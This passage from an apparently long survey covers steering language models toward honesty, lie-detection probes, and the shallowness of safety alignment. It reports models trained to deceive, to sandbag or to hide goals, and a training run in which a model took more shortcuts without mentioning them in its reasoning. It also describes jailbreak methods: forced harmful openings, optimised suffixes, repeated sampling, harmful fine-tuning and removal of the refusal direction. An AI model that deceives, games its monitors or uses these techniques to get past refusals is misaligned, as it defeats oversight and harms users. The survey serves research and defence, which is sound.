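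In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) got a much larger effect from steering. They attribute the weaker earlier results largely to the examples used to find the direction and the choice of layer. To find their own direction, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. One version of the system prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other ends by telling it to deflect. The model wrote a response to each version, and they averaged its hidden states over the response.

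A logistic regression that separates the honest averages from the dishonest ones supplies two things. Its weights, scaled to length one, give a direction *v*. Its constant gives a boundary *m*, the point along that direction where the classifier is undecided. Any token's hidden state *h* has a position ρ = *h* · *v* along the same direction, and tokens with ρ below *m* are on the dishonest side. Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of using this. *Fixed steering* adds the same vector to every token:

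$$h' = h + \alpha\,d\,v$$

where *d* is the distance between the honest and dishonest averages and α sets the strength. *Target steering* changes only tokens on the dishonest side, and moves each of them to the same position *s* on the honest side:

$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,v \quad\text{if } \rho<m$$

*Mirror steering* also leaves the honest side alone, but moves a token further the deeper it lies on the dishonest side:

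$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,v \quad\text{if } \rho<m$$

With invented numbers, suppose the boundary is at 0, the honest average is 2, and the dishonest average is −2. Let α be 1 for the fixed and mirror methods, and let the target be the honest average.

| Position before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All three methods treat a clearly dishonest token alike. They differ on borderline tokens, which mirror steering barely moves, and on honest tokens, which only fixed steering changes. The experiments used much stronger steering than this example. Mirror steering used α = 4, which moves a token across the boundary to seven times its original distance from it.

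The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, steered at layer 26 of 80. In the first two columns of results, the system prompt told the model to hide its mistake, and a judge model scored its honesty from 0 to 100 on 112 new scenarios. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers over the unsteered model's when both responded to ordinary requests.

| Method | Honesty, steering all tokens | Honesty, steering the response only | MASK honesty | Preferred on ordinary requests |
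|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 53.6% | 50% (parity) |
| Fixed | 75 | 38 | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Target | 77 | 42 | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 62 | 42 | 75.5% | about 42% |

Target steering cut the rate of lying on MASK by about 60%, compared with the 15% that Herbster and colleagues cite from Anthropic's study. Fixed steering did nearly as well, so the gain in honesty did not come from editing selectively. Selective editing can limit the damage to the model's other behavior, but on this model only mirror steering did so. Target steering reached the best honesty score but left the model much worse at ordinary requests, because the hidden states for those requests lay close to the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, and the method moved them all the way to its target. On Qwen3.6-27B, target steering preserved the model's general abilities.

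An impaired model might also score better on MASK without being more honest, because MASK doesn't count evasive answers as lies. Mirror steering's 75.5% is therefore the more convincing figure, even though it is slightly lower.

Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers steered only the response. This recovered 14 to 18 points of the 69-point gap between the prompt telling the model to deceive and one telling it to report truthfully, under which it scored 93. The instruction to deceive is in the prompt, so steering the prompt's tokens may weaken it before the model acts on it. Decoding-level methods also act only on the response, and at a later stage than layer 26, so the result is not encouraging for them.

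Given the score of 93, an operator who controls the system prompt does better by asking for honesty than by steering. Steering is more useful when someone else wrote the prompt or further training has altered the model.

The effect lasted through longer exchanges. In each of 20 scenarios, a simulated user questioned the model about its failure over five turns, asking about a different part each time. All three methods kept honesty close to the level of the model that had honest instructions. Fixed steering made the model repeat itself most, and mirror steering least.

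### Does the direction transfer?

Herbster and colleagues then used the same direction in settings unlike the one it came from. In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors have to deceive the other players, they steered only the impostors. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. Impostors also lose if they play badly, so some of the difference may come from the damage target steering does to this model.

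Two tests used models whose weights had changed after the researchers found the direction. One used AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. An AI agent investigating these models identified the behaviour in 80% to 90% of cases when it could steer them towards honesty with either selective method, compared with about 40% when it used the original benchmark's steering tool.

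The other test concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Target steering raised it to 79.4% and mirror steering to 74.6%. Other misbehaviour was harder to remove. The fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and target steering lowered it only to 24.2% and mirror steering to 20.8%.

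So the direction survived at least some changes to the weights. An operator could take it from a trusted version of a model and use it on later versions. But both kinds of fine-tuning were fairly light, and a long run of reinforcement learning might change the hidden states more. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals, which these honesty tests would not detect.

### One honesty signal or several?

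Lie detectors that read a model's internal state transfer poorly from one kind of lie to another. If the model had a single internal signal for honesty, a detector that reads it should recognise every kind of lie. The model may therefore not have such a signal, even though a single direction makes it more honest in many settings.

Part of the problem with these probes is their training data. Some researchers train probes on true and false statements, which teaches the probes to tell the two apart. Others run the model on the same true sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive. Only the instruction differs, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained this way detect intent rather than content. The paper argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that eight earlier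 probes differed mainly in their training data, and that some described as deception probes had in effect been trained to detect lies.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well truth probes transfer between types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five types worked on the other four. It did poorly on lies that flatter the user and on statements that followed a request to play a dishonest person. After such a request, the user expects a false statement, so probes that fail on these statements may have partly learned whether a statement fits the conversation.

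EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a report on a lie-detection contest, describes five linear probes that worked fairly well in single scenarios, but each rated honest responses as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

More flexible detectors have the same weakness. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies in transcripts, training on half of their lie types. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. The training carried over to lie types that were superficially similar. For example, training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped to detect deliberately weak chess play, which also involves a claimed inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

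Some of these "lies" may not be lies. In one example from MASK, a model plays a spokesperson for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination. The spokesperson's manager wants to focus on a packaging defect, and the model tells a customer that a packaging defect caused the recall. The model may represent this claim as false, or it may represent only what its character would say. Hopkins and colleagues also describe cases where a model changes its answer because of a cue in the prompt, then makes up an explanation without access to what caused the change. About a quarter of their labels changed when a second model reviewed them. Such labels group different behaviors together, so a detector trained on them has no single property to learn.

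### Models with verified beliefs

Testing a lie detector properly requires a model that demonstrably believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it automatically. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models trained to deceive. It found little evidence in most of them that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

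Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 reasoning models whose beliefs can be checked. Some know the user's gender but deny knowing it, and one deliberately does badly at mathematics. Each discusses its secret in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer. To check that the models hadn't just learned to write a phrase about the secret, the researchers also gave them new prompts that didn't ask about the hidden knowledge but where it would affect the response. The models that hide the user's gender used it on 60% to 78% of these prompts.

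The study compared four detectors. On ordinary models instructed or pressured to lie by a prompt, the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 trained models, the medians were as follows.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated follow-up questions | Output probabilities | 0.50 |
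| Apollo probe | Hidden states | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Hidden states after the question "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Judge model | Written reasoning | 0.82 |

The output probabilities were useless for detecting trained lies, and the hidden states were little better. A decoding rule that relied on any of these three detectors would often leave the lies in place or alter honest answers. The judge's good result is less informative, because the researchers had selected models that reveal their secrets in their reasoning.

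The Apollo probe and the follow-up questions also failed when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt, rather than training, to produce the same denial of the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe worked on the prompted version and failed only on the trained one, so the fine-tuning itself had disrupted its signal. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses a control that could help explain such changes. It runs each transcript through both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If a detector separates lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model, it is responding to that model's internal state and not just to the text.

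Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors were better at identifying prompted lies in more capable models. Better models may represent their own lies more clearly, so better detectors may be possible. But the best result on Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest models tested, was 0.84 for a detector that read a single layer and not the reasoning.

### Is there a general disposition to deceive?

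Perhaps no universal detector exists because current models have no general disposition to deceive. In Anthropic's comparison, models trained to lie could still identify their own lies when asked separately, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88. A model with a general disposition to deceive would presumably have lied about that too. Similarly, when Casademunt and colleagues presented a censored Qwen3 model's false answer as the work of another system, the model classified it almost as well as an uncensored one did. On this view, training or a prompt produces a falsehood in a particular context without affecting the rest of the model's behavior.

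Emergent misalignment is evidence against a strong version of this argument, because it shows that dishonesty can spread beyond the subject of the training. Llama 3.3 70B lied more on MASK after being trained only on risky financial advice. Models trained to tell particular lies may also do so by reflex, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about deliberate deception from them.

Steering can succeed even when detectors fail. Herbster and colleagues found their direction by contrasting full disclosure with deflection. Pushing a model along it may make the model more forthcoming in general, regardless of why it was holding back, even if the direction can't be used to detect each lie the model tells. Similarly, earlier work on truthfulness found that the best direction for reading a property was not the best one for changing it.

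A candid model might also admit to things it hasn't done. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions without steering it, 17% to 27% of its answers confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour that nobody had trained into it. Counting false confessions with and without steering would help show whether the direction makes a model honest or just more likely to confess.

### When training hides the evidence

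The judge that read the models' written reasoning was the only detector that still worked on trained lies, but training can make that reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the open admissions would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

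Training changed the weights here, so this isn't a test of decoding. But a decoding rule that lowered the probability of words admitting to a shortcut would carry a similar risk, because it wouldn't change the layers that led the model to take the shortcut.

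## Harmlessness: refusal and the first tokens of a response

Replacing Llama 2's output matrix stopped it from giving harmful answers to plainly worded requests, without changing its hidden states. Refusal may be this easy to produce because it depends on so few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its responses.

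### Refusal openings

Aligned models often begin refusals with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues forced the base versions of both models to start with phrases like these, let them continue freely, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each response was harmful.

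| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base, harmful | Gemma 7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a forced opening, the aligned versions gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions. Forcing a five-word opening therefore made the base models about as safe as the aligned ones. Qi and colleagues explain that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and that models should already learn this pattern in pretraining.

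An operator can therefore produce refusals by raising the probability of a few tokens at the start of the response. Doing this for every prompt would make the model refuse harmless requests too, so the operator also needs a way to recognise the harmful ones. The retrained output matrix relied on the hidden states for this.

### How deep safety training goes

To find out which token probabilities safety training had changed, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. At each position *k* they gave the aligned model and its base model the same instruction *x* and the same harmful text so far, and measured

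$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

The divergence between the aligned models and their base models was far higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when their next-token predictions were similar. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*.

An extreme case shows why a model like this can look safe. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one, the model never writes the answer on its own, but it completes the answer for anyone who supplies the first token.

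Several classes of attack exploit shallow alignment, the dependence of refusal on the first few tokens of a response. One forces the response to begin with the start of a harmful answer. The aligned Llama 2 7B continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of such an answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Another searches for text that makes a compliant opening likely when added to the request. A third only samples many times with varied settings. If a model fails to open with a refusal in 2% of samples, for example, 100 independent samples have an 87% chance of including at least one such failure. Qi and colleagues don't claim that shallow alignment explains every successful attack.

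Further training removes refusal just as easily. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, its harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. A penalty that kept the first five tokens' probabilities close to the aligned model's held the rate to 4.6% after the full attack, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. With the penalty, the model could still learn from harmless data. Fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without the penalty.

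Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting more directly in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They compared an aligned model with its base model on safe responses to harmful questions, and picked the 50 tokens whose probability rose most on average after alignment. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. They then changed only the logits of these 50 tokens in Qwen2.5 7B, at every step of the response.

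| Change to the logits of 50 tokens | The selected tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% harmful | 33.5% harmful |
| Add 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block completely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Adding 5 multiplies a token's odds against the other tokens by about 148. A constant shift this large probably also spoils answers to harmless questions, which the test didn't measure. The test also counts garbled text as harmless. The last row is more informative. Even when the model could not write "I" or "cannot", it gave no harmful answer to 58.5% of the prompts. The model therefore kept most of its safety on these prompts without those tokens, although Wang and colleagues conclude that safety relies on a limited set of tokens.

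### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the responses models are trained on. People who write example responses don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

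Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, look for the cause in the gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. They argue that early tokens receive stronger corrections for two reasons. First, an early token is part of the context for every later one, so errors on later tokens also lead to corrections in the weights that shape it. Second, a late token depends on a long context, which dilutes its correction. Their measurements confirm the resulting pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later.

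Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a theorem with a different starting point. They define *autoregressive consistency* as a model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written. A base model that has written "I'm sorry, but I" can predict most of the refusal that follows, so training has little left to correct. When a model trains on an example response, the loss for the correct token *y* is −log *P*(*y*), and its derivative with respect to each logit is

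$$\frac{\partial}{\partial l_v}\big(-\log P(y)\big)=P(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1, its logit receives a correction of size 0.9. If the probability is already 0.99, the correction is only 0.01.

The theorem assumes that the base model gives every token after some position in the training responses a probability above 1 − ε. It also assumes bounds on how strongly the weights affect the logits and on the size of each training step. Under these conditions, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both leave the later token probabilities close to the base model's.

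Real models satisfy the main assumption only loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary text. At 0.5, the correction is still half its maximum size. The bound on step size also limits how far the weights can move in total, so the theorem doesn't cover long or aggressive training. The theorem describes a mechanism that probably contributes to shallow alignment, but it doesn't show that the mechanism accounts for most of it.

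In both accounts, training corrects later tokens too weakly, whether it is supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Bach and colleagues argue that the signal weakens with distance from the start of the response, while Lyu and colleagues argue that it weakens where the text is predictable, so a surprising token should receive a strong correction at any position. A refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very surprising. Qi and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on a few hundred examples of such refusals, placed up to 100 tokens into the response, taught it to recover after starting a harmful answer. This result fits Lyu and colleagues' account better, although the two mechanisms can operate together.

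The consistency account also predicts that the opening has no special status at run time. Lyu and colleagues started responses with a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random later point, and had the model continue. The aligned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B then produced harmful text more than 75% of the time. A safe opening therefore protects the rest of the response only as long as nothing later steers the text toward harm.

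### Contrastive decoding at every token

If safety training has left the probabilities of later tokens unchanged, one could try to correct them during decoding. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tried contrastive decoding. They ran an uncensored version of Qwen2.5 7B with an unsafe system prompt, multiplied its logits by a strength α, and subtracted the result from the logits of the ordinary aligned model. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

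The formula can explain much of this loss. On a harmless request, the two models often have similar logits *l*. Subtracting α*l* from *l* leaves (1 − α)*l*, which has the same effect as raising the temperature to 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 the temperature doubles, and at α = 1 every token becomes equally likely. The subtraction therefore does the most damage where the models agree and no correction is needed. The formula also lacks the plausibility cut-off that Li and colleagues added to keep out nonsensical tokens.

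Bach and colleagues used a contrast that avoids this problem. They penalised only the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference between the two logits:

$$l'_v=l_v^{\text{aligned}}-\alpha\big(l_v^{\text{base}}-l_v^{\text{aligned}}\big)$$

Where the models agree, the penalty is zero and the probabilities don't change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of an attack that forced the first four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most of nine benchmarks changed by less than two points, but the ToxiGen score fell by 4.7. Most of these benchmarks have short answers, so they would miss some damage that a judge of whole responses would notice.

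This is strong evidence that reweighting can extend refusal past the opening. The divergence from the base model also stayed high throughout the response. But the method requires running a base model alongside the aligned one, and contrasting the two can only amplify differences that safety training has already produced, so it cannot replace that training. Bach and colleagues later moved the same penalty into training to avoid running two models. Against much longer forced openings, the retrained Llama 3.1 8B failed in 14.8% of cases, compared with 90.1% before retraining.

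### Detecting, rolling back and revising

Hu and colleagues kept the contrast but did not apply it everywhere. Their system, CARE, withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user while a separate guard model checks the response every 20 tokens. If the guard model flags the response, CARE deletes the withheld tokens, restores the model's earlier state and generates a replacement, up to five times.

The simplest replacement is a fresh sample from the same model. The program can also use contrastive decoding to generate only the replacement, or guide the replacement's tokens with a reward based on the guard model. Hu and colleagues prefer *introspection*, in which the model receives an instruction to criticise its own response and begins with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The quality score is the share of comparisons in which a response beat one written by GPT-4o.

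| Method | Harmful | Quality | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast at every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | 0.01 | |
| Roll back, sample again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66 |
| Roll back, contrast with α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 | 58 |
| Roll back, reward-guided decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61 |
| Roll back, introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57 |

Restricting the contrast to flagged passages restored most of the quality and also lowered the harmful rate. Much of the benefit of introspection came from its opening words. Forcing only those words, without an instruction, gave a harmful rate of 6.09%, compared with 10.06% for fresh sampling. The refusal-opening effect evidently works in the middle of a response too. Adding the instruction lowered the rate further, but it changes the input rather than the decoding.

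The program needs a large enough buffer to back out of a bad passage. A larger buffer, with an average wait of about 120 tokens, reduced the rate of harmful responses to about 1%, while more attempts with a short buffer left it near 4.5%. Quality fell gradually as either the buffer or the number of attempts increased. CARE relies on the guard model to detect harm, so it can't correct harm that the guard model overlooks. A similar classifier scored the final responses and may overlook some of the same harm. The test requests came from an ordinary safety dataset, so the results don't show how CARE would cope with an attacker who targets the guard model.

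### Starting the response again

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) replaces the guard model with the model that is writing the response. It uses the assistant header, the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Safety training repeatedly places refusals right after these tokens. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the program copies the response so far, adds the header to the copy and lets the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the original response. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original.

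The method thus uses shallow alignment by letting the program give the model a new first token at any point. A second version generates no text. It runs the model over the inserted header and applies a linear probe to the resulting hidden state to determine whether to stop.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions after harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens. The last column is the share of XSTest requests that the check wrongly flagged. XSTest is a set of harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words.

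| Method | AdvBench, refused | HEx-PHI, refused | XSTest, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 0.4% | 1.3% | |
| Qi and colleagues' recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | |
| Asking the model if its response is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Header, then generated text | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Header, then probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The first version depends on how well the model already refuses. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens, but with the inserted header it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. A distilled DeepSeek model with weaker refusals benefited much less. The probe still worked nearly perfectly on that model, so the model's hidden states distinguished harmful responses that it would not have refused.

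The probe also worked against attacks that changed the prompt instead of the response, reducing the average success rate of four such attacks on Gemma 2 9B from over 50% to 2%. These attacks hide the harmful intent at the start, when the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations still overlap. As the response goes on, the text reveals the harm, and the states separate more clearly at the inserted header but not at the latest ordinary token.

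Both versions belong at the decoding level, but they are more limited than general reweighting because they can only stop a response. Some harmful tokens may reach the user before the check, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the check off. Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the response's length, whereas a guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response.

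### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues also tried to deepen refusal through training. Their *recovery examples* combine a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a sudden refusal. They fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 7B on 256 of these examples, using up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in half of the cases and none in the rest. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's earlier answers to keep its other behaviour unchanged.

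| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General ability barely changed. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, where the score fell from 51.8 to 49.5. The retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025) reports that Prateek Mittal, a senior author of the study, considers deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

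Recovery weakens in situations beyond those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that models with this training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, well past the 100 used in training. Lyu and colleagues found a similar limit when they moved the harmful text. They trained Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings of 50 tokens, which reduced the success rate of such openings to 9.0%, but passages of the same length inserted after the start of a refusal still succeeded 22.3% of the time. They then trained another copy on inserted passages, placing each one at whichever of 32 positions was worst for the model. Against this copy, inserted passages succeeded 3.4% of the time and harmful openings 11.0%.

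Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, deepened refusal without any examples of recovery. They used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, ordered from easy to hard. A pair is easy if the untrained model's own answer is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, and harder pairs also enter gradually within each stage. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference from which DPO measures further change.

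Kumar and colleagues started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which others had removed the built-in refusals. To measure depth, they took unsafe responses and calculated how much training had lowered the probability of each token:

$$\delta(t)=\log p_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Between token positions 20 and 100, the natural log of the token probability fell by an average of 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. A typical token was therefore 27 times less likely than before training with ordinary DPO, and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the average harmful response rate fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. The models refused almost none of the harmless requests in XSTest.

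Even ordinary DPO's 3.3 is a substantial change so far into a response. DPO trains directly against whole unsafe responses, so it has more opportunity to affect later tokens than training on refusals alone. But making particular harmful answers less likely doesn't rule out others. With a forced opening, Qwen3 8B still gave harmful responses 23.5% of the time after the curriculum, much less often than the 60.0% after ordinary DPO.

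Recovery training and the curriculum both change the weights, although reweighting could in principle produce the same output. Bach and colleagues' contrast suggests that decoding can achieve some of the same effect in practice, at least for short forced openings. But the correction came from the difference between two trained models, and a fixed list of tokens to promote would not provide it.

### Deciding before answering

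Two methods from late 2026 train the model to assess a request before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. Its models first describe the user's intent, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and then respond. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful, but only if a response follows.

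| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, unmodified model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Safe responses, new format through a prompt only | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Safe responses, after training | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused, before and after | 10.0%, 20.4% | 7.2%, 26.4% |

The rates of safe responses are averages over five sets of conversations. On the set written by human attackers, the trained Llama model responded safely only 58.5% of the time. The attacks also followed fixed scripts and did not adapt to the new format.

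The effect of training is still concentrated in a short stretch of text here. The trained model's token probabilities differed most around the decision from those of the same model prompted to use the format without training, then gradually converged with them. Forcing the decision "refuse" produced a safe response in every case, even before training, so a decoding-level change that supplies the refusal-opening effect is enough to carry out the decision. Making the right decision is harder, and training did this better than the prompt alone. Removing the decision from the format did more damage than any other change Ma and colleagues tried, even though the model still assessed the user's intent.

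*SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that reason at length before they answer. A judge model gives separate rewards for recognising the risk in the reasoning, keeping the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful alternatives. Training also includes mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. When a safety correction would work against a reasoning correction, the method removes the conflicting part.

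In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average score on the safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on general tasks fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Over-refusal was a more serious side effect. The model wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests before training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered this to 22.3% but slightly reduced safety.

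Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On a benchmark that scores answers and reasoning separately, 94.6% of its answers were safe before training, but only 38.0% of its reasoning met the standard. Training raised these figures to 98.8% and 73.0%. A forced refusal at the start of the answer could have achieved most of the improvement in the answers, but it could not have changed the reasoning, which the model writes first.

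## Harmlessness: how models represent harm and refusal

The retrained output matrix and the probe at the assistant header both worked because the model's hidden states already separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers have also changed this separation directly to find out how a harmful request leads to a refusal.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the hidden states *h* separately for the two groups, at the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

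$$r=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\ \text{harmful}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\ \text{harmless}}h(x)$$

Averaging mostly cancels what varies within each group, such as the subject of a request, and leaves what differs between the groups. Each layer and token gives its own candidate direction. For each model, Arditi and colleagues kept the one that affected refusal most while changing other behaviour little.

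Adding this direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests, so it is sufficient for refusal. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous. The direction is also necessary, in the sense that removing the part of each hidden state that lies along it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before.

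Removing the refusal direction had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on two knowledge and science tests and on grade-school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

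Llama 2 is a partial exception to the claim that refusal requires this direction. Without the direction, the 7B model gave harmful responses to 79.9% of a standard set of requests, but that fell to 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The model could evidently still follow those guidelines by some other means.

The refusal direction also helps explain jailbreaks that add optimised text to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, adding one such string to harmful requests reduced the hidden state's similarity to this direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This analysis covered only one string in one model.

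The direction's meaning is harder to establish, because the harmful and harmless instructions also differ in whether the model refuses them, and subtracting averages can't separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. The method for selecting a direction from the candidates may also favour the wording of refusals. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes a selection score that compares the probability of typical refusal tokens, such as "Sorry", with that of all other tokens at the first position of the response. A direction chosen this way controls how responses open, but it may have other effects too.

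The method still works on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used it to find refusal directions in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B by comparing requests the model refused with requests it didn't, then checked the directions by adding and removing them.

### Several directions, one trade-off

Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, so the result can't show that there is only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for any direction with two properties. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving responses to harmless ones almost unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions, each in the shape of a cone:

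$$\{\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N:\ \lambda_i\ge 0\}$$

The vectors *b* are at right angles to one another, and any mixture of them with no negative weights controls refusal.

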